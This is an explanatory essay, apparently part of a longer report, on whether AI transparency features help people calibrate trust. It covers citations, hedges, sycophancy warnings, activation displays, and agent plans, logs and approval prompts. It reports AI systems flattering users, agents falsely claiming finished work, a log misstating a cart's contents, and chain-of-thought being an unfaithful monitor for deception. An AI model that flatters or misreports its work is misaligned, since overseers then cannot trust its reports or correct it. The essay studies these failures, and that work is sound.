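# AI transparency features that raise trust without tracking reliability

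## Trust, reliability and goods whose quality buyers cannot judge

Transparency features are the parts of an AI product that show people how the system works, what it did or how much confidence it assigns to its output. Examples include the web links under a chatbot's answer, a written reason for a loan refusal, a confidence score beside a diagnosis, and the action log of an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks such as editing files or sending email with little supervision). Designers usually justify these features by saying they help users judge when to rely on the system.

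Some of these features raise trust without helping people judge quality. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people rate a chatbot's answers on a ten-point scale. Ratings rose by about 0.4 points when the answers came with relevant links, and by about 0.1 when the links were taken at random from other people's questions, though the second gain is small enough to be chance. The same model wrote every answer, so adding links did not improve the answers themselves.

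Too much trust in an AI leads people to act on wrong answers, and too little leads them to reject good ones. In most markets, buyers correct such mistakes by trying a product and going elsewhere if it disappoints. But many AI services resemble the work of a doctor or a car mechanic, whose customers often cannot judge the quality even after the job is done. Economists call such services credence goods and have spent fifty years studying when their sellers behave honestly.

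### Reliability, trust and reliance

*Reliability* is how often a system does the task correctly and without harm under the conditions of use. It does not depend on what anyone believes about the system. A system that scores well on a test may perform worse under other conditions, so the simulated AI market in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) contains two kinds of bad system. Some have lower measured accuracy than the good systems, and others match them on measured accuracy but generalise worse.

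*Perceived trust* is what people say they believe about a system's reliability, which Ding and colleagues measured with a single slider. *Reliance* is acting on a system's output or letting an action go ahead. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) summarises earlier research on automation in which workload, time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence all affect whether trust turns into reliance. A radiologist with forty scans left at the end of a shift may go along with a tool she distrusts, and a self-assured colleague may ignore a tool he rates highly. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for observing which outputs and actions people accept.

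*Appropriate trust* rises and falls with reliability, so that people accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones. Liao and Sundar distinguish calibration (the level of trust matches the system's trustworthiness) from resolution (trust changes when trustworthiness changes). Someone who correctly believes that a tool is right nine times in ten has well-calibrated trust, but may still be unable to tell which outputs to reject.

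Liao and Sundar also cite a test from the computer scientist Alon Jacovi and colleagues, in which trust is warranted if it changes when an experimenter changes the system's actual trustworthiness. The random-link experiment instead kept the system the same and changed only the display.

Displays can influence trust this way because users cannot see reliability directly. They see what Liao and Sundar call trustworthiness cues, which appear in the interface, the documentation and the system's writing style. Readers with enough time and knowledge can study the content itself, but others rely on rules of thumb, such as assuming that a page with many links is thorough. Whoever designs the cues can therefore influence trust to some extent without changing the system's reliability.

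Agents also have an *oversight interface*, the screens and prompts through which a person watches, approves or stops an AI system's actions. Examples include a stop button and a box that requests permission before a coding agent runs a command. Relying on an agent is riskier than relying on a chatbot. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) point out in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that a small misreading by a system with tools can modify data or alter permissions, while the same misreading by a chatbot would only produce a wrong sentence.

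### Search, experience and credence goods

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson sorted goods by when buyers learn their quality. Buyers can inspect search goods before they pay, but they learn the quality of experience goods only by consuming them (restated in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of a search good and wine as an example of an experience good.

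Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods to the list, with repair services as the typical case. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, describe a repair shop whose customer can judge afterwards whether the service was sufficient but not whether it was necessary. The problem arises because the seller has expertise that the customer lacks, and because the same seller both diagnoses and fixes the fault, which is cheaper than separating the two jobs. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, find the same pattern among doctors, lawyers, taxi drivers, computer specialists and financial advisers.

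The term has since acquired two meanings, which Dulleck and colleagues take care to separate. One could call them hidden need and hidden quality.

With a hidden need, buyers do not know what they require, but they can see the result. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, imagine a broken-down car that needs only an adjustment to the motor. If the mechanic replaces the whole engine, the car runs, and its owner notices no difference except on the bill. The owner gains nothing from repairs beyond what is sufficient and does not know how much that is, whereas a wine drinker enjoys a better bottle more and knows which quality she prefers. A seller of repairs can therefore do too much, do too little or bill for work that was never done.

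With a hidden quality, buyers know what they want but cannot see whether they got it or feel any benefit if they did. Dulleck and colleagues mention organic food, tuna from boats that spare dolphins, and electricity from low-emission power stations, which lights a bulb no differently from any other electricity.

Buyers need different protection depending on whether they can't judge what they need or can't judge the quality of what they get. A customer who doesn't know which repair her car needs can still tell if it won't start afterwards, so she can complain, and a guarantee is useful to her. A customer who can't tell how a fish was caught won't find out after buying it, so someone has to inspect the fishing boat.

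Most of the formal economics uses the hidden-need meaning, but writers on AI often mean something closer to hidden quality. *AI as a Credence Good* (2026), for example, starts from the observation that users can see a model's price, interface and speed, but even after using it they can often only partly see its reliability, its tendency to make things up and the harm its errors later cause.

Both meanings fit some uses of AI, but some uses fit neither. A tool that drafts letters in the user's own language is mostly an experience good, because the user can read the letter and tell whether it is good enough. The same is true of an image generator.

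A coding agent working for someone who cannot read code presents a hidden need. The shop owner asks for a repair to a broken checkout page, the page works again, and she has no way to tell whether the job required an hour of the most expensive model or a minute of the cheapest, or whether the agent had to rewrite forty files to do it. (Dulleck and colleagues already counted the provision of software among their prime examples in 2011.)

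An employer cannot tell whether software that screens job applications picked the best candidates, because the employer never learns how the rejected ones would have done. The quality of medical and legal answers is often hard to judge too, since an error may take years to surface, if it surfaces at all. Customers also cannot check most assurances about how a system works, such as that an agent kept their data private or that its code contains no security hole.

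How a service is classified also depends on the buyer. Dulleck and Kerschbamer write that a patient with a medical education might be able to tell whether a treatment is necessary, and a programmer can similarly read the agent's forty files. Such checking can turn a credence good into something like an experience good, but its cost is an obstacle, because AI makes work cheap to produce but not to judge, according to an MIT Sloan article on the working paper "Some Simple Economics of AGI".

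People also cannot always judge a system from its advice. *Algorithmic advice as a credence good*, by Biermann, Horton and Walter, reports an online experiment in which 1,263 people did an estimation task with help from an algorithm whose quality they could not verify. The experiment covers only one task, but it supports the starting point of *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), that consumers who consult a language model in place of a professional cannot adequately evaluate its expertise.

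### How little a clean record proves

People who use these systems every day learn about failures that are common and easy to see, but they probably encounter too few rare failures to learn much about them.

Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* at each use, and that one use has no bearing on the next. The chance of *n* uses without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, since any higher rate would have made a clean record less likely still. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0, near enough. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

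*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Three hundred good answers in a row rule out only failure rates above 1%, and a user who asks ten questions a day needs a month to get that many. To rule out rates above one in 10,000, the same user would need 30,000 good answers in a row, which would take more than eight years, and the vendor will have replaced the model many times by then.

Whether 1% is tolerable depends on the job. It may be fine for restaurant tips, but it is alarming for an agent that can pay invoices.

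A clean record is also weak evidence for choosing between products. A system that fails on average once in 100 uses has a 37% chance of getting through its first 100 without a failure, and a system ten times as reliable has a 90% chance. The better system is therefore only about two and a half times as likely to produce a clean record over 100 uses.

This bound assumes that users notice every failure. If they notice only a share *s*, it becomes 3/(*s* × *n*). After 300 apparently good answers, someone who catches one error in five can rule out only failure rates above 5%. When quality is hidden, *s* is close to zero, and users learn almost nothing about the failure rate however long they use the system. When the need is hidden, *s* may be high for work that leaves the problem unsolved and zero for unnecessary work.

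Confidence grows with every satisfactory use. Kasneci and Kasneci call the result calibration debt: people come to rely on a system more than independent evidence warrants, and severe failures are too rare to correct this. Their argument is schematic, and they give no data on how large the debt is in practice. The 3/*n* bound does explain, though, why ordinary use would be slow to reduce it.

The seller is much better placed than any single customer to learn how often a system fails. If 10,000 customers each use it 300 times, a failure rate of one in 100,000 would produce about thirty failures in three million uses. Any given customer is unlikely to see even one, but the seller can learn from those that someone recognises and reports.

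### Measuring discrimination

To find out whether a transparency feature produces appropriate trust or merely more of it, one has to measure two things separately. One is people's general readiness to accept outputs. The other is *discrimination*, how well they tell correct outputs from wrong ones. Psychologists have a standard measure of discrimination, *d′* (pronounced "d prime"), from signal detection theory, the study of how observers pick out faint signals from noise:

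*d′* = *z*(share of correct outputs accepted) − *z*(share of wrong outputs accepted)

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(80%) is 0.84 and *z*(90%) is 1.28. The formula is based on a simple model in which each output looks more or less sound to the user, correct outputs look sounder on average, and the user accepts any output that looks sounder than some threshold. *d′* is the distance between how sound correct and wrong outputs look on average. It is zero when users accept both at the same rate. Lowering the threshold makes users accept more of both but does not change *d′*.

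In a hypothetical system, users accept 80% of correct outputs and 50% of wrong ones, so *d′* = *z*(80%) − *z*(50%) = 0.84 − 0 = 0.84. The designers add a feature, and acceptance rises to 90% and 67%. Now *d′* = *z*(90%) − *z*(67%) = 1.28 − 0.44 = 0.84. Users trust the system more, but they distinguish correct outputs from wrong ones only as well as before. The table also includes a feature that does help them distinguish the two, and it assumes 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong.

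| | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | *d′* | Number of wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feature | 80% | 50% | 0.84 | 50 |
| Feature that only raises trust | 90% | 67% | 0.84 | 67 |
| Feature that improves discrimination | 90% | 33% | 1.72 | 33 |

Subtracting one acceptance rate from the other would misleadingly suggest that the trust-raising feature makes users worse judges, because the gap shrinks from 30 points to 23 when the feature is added. Percentages bunch together as they approach 100, and *z* corrects for this by assuming that the impressions follow bell curves of equal width. Real impressions may not, so small differences in *d′* call for some caution.

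A feature that leaves *d′* unchanged can still be worth having. In the example, users accept 90 more correct outputs and 17 more wrong ones, which may be a net benefit if they were too suspicious to begin with. It becomes a net loss when accepting a wrong output does more than about five times as much harm as accepting a correct one does good. That ratio is well below five for a film recommendation and far above five for a drug dose or a command that deletes a database.

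Computing *d′* requires knowing which outputs are wrong. Experimenters know this because they choose the tasks, but a company monitoring its own product usually has only the overall acceptance rate, which in this example rises from 77% to 88% and looks like an improvement.

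## Explanations, citations, confidence displays and warnings

Few experiments on transparency features measure whether the features help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Most ask people how much they trust an answer, and some also record whether their decisions improve. If a study uses only a trust questionnaire, a feature that lowers trust in every answer looks as protective as one that helps people find the mistakes.

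### Explanations

In the estimation experiment by Biermann and colleagues, participants could not verify the algorithm's quality. Those who read an explanation of how it worked became better at recognising its bias but made much worse decisions. Others saw the correct answer after every round, and their decisions improved.

It is unclear why understanding an algorithm hurts, but people who learn of a bias may overcorrect for it. If an algorithm guesses 10% too high, a user who knows only that it guesses high might take off 30% and end up further from the truth than if they had accepted the advice. Seeing correct answers teaches people the size of the error as well as its direction.

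Some explanations describe the technology in general rather than the particular answer. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 American adults AI-written answers to nine search questions, on subjects such as gun control and vaccine schedules. The wording of each answer stayed the same, and only the features around it varied. Participants rated each answer on five qualities, including accuracy and completeness, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

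One group first read a short text adapted from Google's account of its AI search. The text listed advantages and drawbacks, and included the claim that checking against web results reduces the system's errors. Reading it changed trust by an average of −0.01 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. But it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI, who presumably had the least experience to judge the claims by.

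Many products now also display a model's reasoning, the intermediate steps it writes before answering (its "chain of thought"). Readers may take these steps as a record of how the model reached its answer. Researchers call displayed reasoning *faithful* if it reflects what actually produced the answer. The steps may not be faithful, because they are also text that the model generates. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) gives the example of a model that puts agreeing with the user above accuracy while nothing in its text shows this. Citing an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, the paper calls long chains of thought a noisy and potentially unfaithful way to monitor a model for deception.

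Karny and colleagues review earlier research which found that unfaithful explanations can still raise trust. In other experiments they describe, visible reasoning made people more confident and more willing to take advice when the reasoning was correct. However, people's trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the answer, rather than on how good the reasoning was. Agreement is little help to someone who consults a model because they don't know the answer.

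Displayed reasoning can be useful even when it isn't faithful. A reader who finds a wrong sum in step three has reason to doubt the answer, whether or not the model relied on that sum. But the reader cannot check whether the steps leave something out, so faithfulness is a hidden quality in the economists' sense, like how canned tuna was caught.

### Citations

Links under an answer suggest that it has sources and that the reader can check it. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, ChatGPT wrote the answer and the researchers' software then searched Google for pages that matched it, so even the relevant links were not the answer's sources. Participants asked ten questions of their own and saw zero, one or five numbered links, whose addresses appeared when they moved the mouse over the numbers. Five links raised trust no more than one did.

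Participants looked at the addresses for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with links, just under 10%, and more than half of the people who saw links never looked at any. Those who checked an answer tended to trust it less. Checking may create doubt, or people may check answers they already doubt. The experiment cannot separate the two because participants chose when to check. Answers with random links that people inspected scored 7.55 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.73 for answers without links, a difference well within chance.

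Li and Aral found that links raised trust by 0.09 points on their seven-point scale. Trust differed by only 0.02 points between intact sets of links and sets that contained a bad one, a difference that could easily be chance. People were also more willing to share an answer with a friend if it had links, whether or not the links were sound.

The bad sets still contained mostly good links, however. For seven of the nine questions, the researchers replaced a single link with a broken, invalid or invented one. For the other two, on inflation and vaccines, they changed nothing because Google's original answers already came with hallucinated references. The links under the inflation answer still raised trust significantly.

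This may explain why the two experiments seem to disagree about bad links. Ding and colleagues' participants gave lower ratings when every link was random than when the links were relevant. It is fairly easy to notice that every link is unrelated, but harder to spot one bad link among several good ones. A single bad link is probably closer to what users of a real product encounter, so the finding that people overlook it is more worrying.

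The effects are small, but a gain of 0.09 points on a seven-point scale is still about twice the difference that Li and Aral found between text labelled as AI-written and the same text presented as an ordinary search result. Made-up popularity figures had a larger effect. Some participants saw a randomly chosen percentage of users who had supposedly found the information helpful, and low percentages reduced trust by about 0.2 points compared with high ones.

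Neither experiment varied whether the answers were correct, so neither can show whether links help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Links could help if people read the pages behind them. Li and Aral's participants did click more and spend longer on answers with links, but people also overstate how much they check. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave people medical questions and AI answers with links. Participants opened a link for about a third of the answers, but said they had relied on their own reading of the linked sources for about two thirds. One participant explained that a link title matching the AI's answer was enough.

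### Confidence displays

A confidence display is supposed to show how likely an answer, or part of one, is to be wrong. Products use colours, numbers or phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". These displays can directly help people spot errors only if the content they mark as low-confidence is more likely to be wrong.

Li and Aral tested coloured highlighting. They marked statements in green where a valid reference supported them, and in orange where they had found conflicting evidence online. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on average. Answers with only orange marks scored 0.34 points below answers with both colours. If participants saw the two versions equally often, these figures imply that orange marks alone lowered trust by about a third of a point, while the two colours together left it roughly where it was without any marks. (The paper itself describes both versions as lowering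 trust.)

Lower trust may have been the right response, since the orange marks pointed to real conflicts in the evidence. But participants only rated each answer as a whole, so the experiment shows that orange marks make people warier, but not whether they become warier of the claims where the evidence conflicts.

Kim and colleagues asked 404 participants eight yes-or-no medical questions each and let them use any source they liked. Most participants saw answers from an AI system that was right on four questions and wrong on four. For some, half of the AI's answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For others, the hedges were impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

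First-person hedges raised the share of questions that participants answered correctly from 64% to 73%. Impersonal hedges raised it to 68%, an improvement that could be due to chance. Participants without AI did best, at 74%, but that is weak evidence about AI in general, because the system tested was wrong on half of the yes-or-no questions, no better than random guessing.

The researchers also estimated participants' accuracy separately for questions the AI got right and questions it got wrong. On a yes-or-no question, a participant who answers wrongly when the AI is wrong has accepted its answer, so one can calculate *d′* from these estimates.

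| Answers seen | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges used | 89% | 67% | 0.76 |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92% | 56% | 1.26 |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89% | 48% | 1.29 |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 95% | 67% | 1.18 |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83% | 52% | 0.91 |

These values are rough because they rest on four correct and four wrong answers, and the top row comes from a different statistical model than the others. Still, first-person hedges seem to have helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones, rather than only lowering their trust in all answers. Impersonal hedges made people reject more correct answers as well as more wrong ones, and *d′* was lower for answers with such a hedge than for answers without one.

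Oddly, the first-person group told right answers from wrong ones about equally well whether or not an answer had a hedge. The researchers had placed the hedges at random, so the hedges gave no information about which answers were wrong. The most likely explanation is that the hedges made people check more. Participants in that group reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. Some of that caution probably carried over to answers without a hedge. A drawback is that this group was less willing to use the system in future.

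Highlighting can do more when it coincides with errors. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between pairs of cars by comparing each car's cargo space with its length. In an initial experiment with 90 people, the AI search tool tended to give a wrong figure for one car. On the task involving that car, 47% of the people using the AI tool chose correctly, compared with 93% of those using an ordinary search engine. The two groups rated their tools about equally reliable.

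The researchers then gave 120 people an AI tool and, for some participants, coloured the measurements in its answers. A measurement appeared in red if the model had assigned it a probability of 50% or less when generating it. On the task where the model tended to err, 26% of participants chose correctly without colours, 53% with red marks alone, and 58% with red and green marks. Accuracy on the easy tasks was high with or without colours, so the marks did not simply make people reject all the tool's answers.

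Most of the improvement came from people asking again. Among participants who saw the colours and asked the tool to compare the two cars directly, 5 of 24 followed up on the second task, where the answers were mostly right, and 15 of 31 followed up on the third, where the answers were often wrong. But the researchers had set up conditions that suited the display. They gave the model correct measurements for everything except the first query of the third task, so errors came with low confidence and a second query usually fixed them. The same colours would help users much less if the model were confidently wrong or repeated its mistake.

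People may also misread numerical scores, even accurate ones. A score is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 80% of the days for which a model gives an 80% chance of rain. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tested calibrated and uncalibrated scores on 150 people deciding whether to cancel outdoor plans and 175 deciding on loans. In the rain task, calibration cut the average gap between the stated and actual frequencies from about 9 percentage points to less than 1. Calibration made no clear difference to people's trust or to how closely their decisions followed the scores, but only 30 to 35 people saw each version, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

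The researchers then adjusted the scores for the way people perceive probabilities. Prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk, describes the perceived size of a probability *p* as

*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ).

With γ = 0.71, a value fitted to Americans, a stated 90% feels like about 79% and a stated 10% like about 17%. The adjusted display shows roughly 90% to make people feel a 79% chance. People's decisions followed the adjusted scores more closely than the calibrated ones, but their stated trust did not change.

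Whether that is an improvement depends on the model. The adjustment makes people rely more on the scores, and in the rain task it did so even for the uncalibrated model. It also shows users a number the designer knows is wrong. Neither task shows that people got better at telling good predictions from bad ones.

### Warnings

A warning describes a weakness of the whole system, so it looks the same beside a good answer and a bad one. Lawmakers in California and New York have considered such labels for AI companions. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested labels warning about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong.

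The 2,610 participants each discussed a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label, and another saw a banner stating only that the chatbot was an AI. The third group's banner added that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the fourth group's also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

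The plain AI label had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. The two sycophancy warnings reduced participants' trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and their trust in its performance by 0.11. Participants also found it less objective and were less inclined to use it again. But the warnings did not reliably change how strongly participants believed they were in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

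The contrast is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The warnings lowered trust in performance by 0.11 standard deviations and people's belief that they were in the right by nearly as much, 0.08 to 0.09. The margin of error for the effect on belief includes both zero and a reduction of 0.2, so the warnings may have had a small benefit. The estimated effects on willingness to make amends are close to zero and differ in direction. The experiment also had no group that talked to a chatbot without the flattering instructions, so it cannot show how much of an influence the flattery had that a warning could remove.

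People who had seen a one-sentence warning at the top of the screen still felt just as understood and cared for by the chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work through this feeling. They also mention that people often accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. Either would explain why someone can believe a warning that a chatbot flatters its users and still come away more confident of being right.

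More specific warnings have not clearly worked better. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in Britain fifteen images of skin lesions, each with an AI system's cancer score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. They first told one group that rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction, even though the lesion was the same.

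This group rated individual predictions somewhat differently from people who had seen no examples, but its answers on a general trust questionnaire did not differ once the researchers allowed for people's prior attitudes. Whether its ratings were also better calibrated depended on how the researchers measured the system's performance. For trust in the predictions, the two groups' calibration differed on three of the six measures.

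Trust was also no better calibrated after fifteen cases than at the start, which is not very surprising because the participants never learned which predictions had been right. They hardly distinguished between trusting a prediction, finding it trustworthy and thinking it accurate, which suggests that trust questionnaires may often measure one general impression.

### A display of neural activations

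The features above describe an output or the system in general. Karny and colleagues instead based a display on activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes text. They wanted to show users how a chatbot's behaviour was shifting during a conversation, for instance towards flattery or coldness, even when its wording gave little sign of it.

They did this for six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy, in the small open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For sycophancy, they had the model answer a set of questions under instructions to be sycophantic, and again under instructions to be honest. Subtracting the average activations in the honest answers from those in the sycophantic ones gave a list of numbers **v**, which one can picture as an arrow pointing from honesty towards sycophancy. Each time a user sent a message, the software read the activations **a** at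 its last token (a word or piece of a word), just before the reply began, and computed

*s* = (**a** · **v**) / ‖**v**‖².

The score *s* increases as the activations lie further in the direction of the arrow. A circular chart showed the scores for all six traits, and a second panel showed how a chosen trait changed over the conversation.

In the experiment, 246 people rated a chatbot's traits before and after talking to it for ten minutes. The first conversation had no display, and people's ratings were further from the chatbot's trait scores after it than before. For a second conversation, some participants again had no display, some had a chart that never changed, and some had the full version, which updated after every message. Having a display of either kind brought ratings about 0.36 standard deviations closer to the scores than having none. The updating version brought them 0.32 standard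 deviations closer than the fixed chart did.

Participants who never had a display finished the study more confident that they could predict the chatbot's behaviour, and more trusting of it, although their ratings were no more accurate. Those who had a display did not become more confident. An ordinary chat may therefore make people feel that they understand a chatbot better than they do.

The study measured participants' accuracy against the same kind of scores that the display showed, so a participant who trusted the chart would do well even if the chart were wrong. One participant called a chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy, while its empathy score was negative throughout. This counted as a large error, although the chatbot's replies did read as supportive.

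The researchers tested the scores on artificial prompts written to produce each trait at ten different strengths, and the scores explained at least 90% of the variation. This is good evidence that the scores measure something real, but the prompts named the trait outright. The study also shows that ordinary people can follow a reading of a model's internal state and use it to revise their impressions, but not that they then make better decisions, such as ignoring flattering advice.

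### What the successful features share

The clearest gains came from showing people the correct answer after each round, using first-person hedges and colouring doubtful numbers. The activation display also belongs in this group if its scores are sound. All of these except the hedges gave people information that varied from case to case with the system's behaviour. A general explanation or a permanent banner cannot provide such information, and links provide it only to readers who open them.

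The hedges show that a feature can also work without containing such information, as long as it sends people to a source that does. Kim and colleagues' participants could search the web, and Spatharioti and colleagues' participants could ask the question again. Li and Aral's participants could only give a rating, and they spent less time on answers that were highlighted. The same kind of marking may therefore lead people to check answers in one product but only make them vaguely suspicious in another, depending on how easy it is to check.

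Stated trust was a poor guide to which features worked. Colours doubled the share of correct choices on the hard task but did not clearly change how reliable people said the tool was. The sycophancy warnings changed what people said about the chatbot but little else. A company relying on user surveys would have seen little reason to keep the colours and might have been pleased with the warning banner.

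Every success that improved decisions also depended on someone having access to the truth. The researchers knew the correct answers to the estimation task, the medical facts were in reference works, and car makers publish their measurements. An employer who sees a red mark beside a rejected job applicant has no similar source to check.

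## Plans, action logs and approval prompts for AI agents

A chatbot user has to judge only the answer, but someone overseeing an agent also has to judge the agent's actions and sometimes decide beforehand whether to allow them. To help with this, agents commonly offer up to four displays: a plan before they start, a log of each step while they work, a summary at the end, and permission prompts before certain actions.

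### Where errors can hide

A plan lists the steps an agent intends to take. It may leave out something the user asked for, and even a complete plan does not show how well the agent will carry it out. An agent may plan to book a hotel under a certain price and then book one above it.

A log, which researchers also call a trace, records the agent's actions in order, often with screenshots and stated reasons. It may contain one wrong step among hundreds of correct ones. It can also be false, since the agent writes much of its text. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), participants ordered a pizza through Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that operates a web browser. One participant added two side dishes, read in the log that the cart held three items, and believed it, although the cart held only two.

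A summary is quick to read because it omits details, which may include the agent's guesses. The same participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. For six of them, the agent could not find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Only three of the six noticed.

A permission prompt lets the user approve or reject one action, but it often shows a command without its effect. A request to run a program called setup.py looks routine, but approving it means approving everything the program contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports about agents and files and finds that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them.

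Many users know that an agent's account of its work may be wrong. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 software developers. Of these, 41% said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken. Only 20% kept or audited logs of what their agents did.

Approval prompts can also be useful when they catch no errors, because they leave the decision with the user. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 students use an agent for five everyday tasks, including writing and sending an email to a professor. The students wanted the agent to ask before sending the email more than before any other action (a rating of 4.65 out of 5). They disliked the agent acting without a preview even when they thought the result was good.

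### Reading and editing plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether involving people in an agent's work helps them judge it. The 248 participants supervised an agent on six simulated tasks, such as exchanging currency, setting an alarm and planning a trip to Japan. Some could edit the agent's plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and some could do neither. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, so its error rates are a poor guide to those of today's agents. People's responses to the errors are more likely to still apply.

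Three of the initial plans were flawless and three had faults. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to lead to a correct result. Among those who could not edit the plans, an average of about 87% trusted the flawless ones and about 87% trusted the faulty ones, so *d′* was roughly zero. The faulty plans were all for the tasks that people in a pilot study had found riskier, yet these participants were no more suspicious of them. The researchers think the tidy, numbered steps made every plan look plausible.

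However, a plan's quality was a poor guide to its outcome. When the agent worked alone, a faulty plan for paying off a credit card led to the correct result 78% of the time. A flawless travel plan did so only 6% of the time, because the agent usually picked an itinerary that did not fit the request. The researchers counted trust in the credit card plan as a mistake and trust in the travel plan as good judgement, although users who trusted the credit card plan would mostly have been satisfied and those who trusted the travel plan mostly disappointed.

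Editing the plans fixed some faults and introduced others. The currency plan put a purchase and a sale into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step. Without editing, it always missed a transaction, and even with editing, only 10% to 13% of participants got the right result. Participants also changed plans that had no faults. In the alarm task, correct results fell from 95% to 75% when participants could edit the plan and then let the agent run.

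Approving each action worked better on the travel task, raising correct results from 6% to 23%. But it did not make people better at judging the final results. About 65% of their judgements were right, whether or not they had taken part in the work. Taking part lowered their confidence, which seems reasonable because the agent failed about half the time.

### Redesigning the log

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, most of whom worked at Microsoft Research, ran three studies on how people find errors in an agent's log. Each study had only twelve participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had used agents before.

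In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once on Magentic-UI and could step in at any time. The final result was wrong in one of nine attempts at the pizza order, five of ten attempts to collect recipes, and ten of twelve attempts at the aquarium question. Participants found the log long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer. One noticed that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

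The second study tested three kinds of overview, each shown beside the full log, and participants judged whether finished tasks had the right answer. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A short text linked each claim to a screenshot. A checklist listed the requirements for the answer and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist.

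Each overview came with different tasks, which may explain some of these differences. The participants' explanations are more informative. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake, since "search the museum's site, find the price, multiply by four" is a sensible procedure even if the agent read the wrong price.

For the third study, the researchers combined the checklist and the log in one display and linked each item to the steps that supported it. Twelve new people each judged eight finished tasks, half of which had wrong answers. They used the original log for four tasks and the combined display for the other four. The table gives the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages, measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a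 large one.

| | Original log | Redesigned log | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when an error was caught | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Judgements that were right | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when an error was missed (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

People found errors faster and were about as accurate as before, but they became more confident when they missed an error. They were rating confidence in their own verdict, so when they had accepted a wrong answer, the rating amounted to confidence that the agent was right.

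With so few participants, all three results are shaky. The first two intervals include zero and the third nearly does.

The counts implied by the published averages make the redesign look even less useful. Participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with the original log and the same number with the new one. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from correct answers, two of which people had rejected with the original log.

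The new log also seems to have removed the doubt people felt when they accepted a wrong answer. With the original log, people rated their confidence at 5.0 when they rightly accepted an answer and at 3.6 when they wrongly accepted one. With the new log, the ratings were 4.7 and 4.8. People who recheck answers they feel unsure about would have caught some of their mistakes with the original log, but with the new one they would have felt no less sure of their mistakes. This comparison rests on only eleven missed errors under each design, so a larger study would need to confirm it.

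The green check marks beside completed requirements may have caused this. The researchers placed them by hand based on what the agent reported, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a check mark. A product that generated the marks from the log would have the same problem. Participants could also use a web browser, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the difference between the two designs.

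### Permission prompts and approval fatigue

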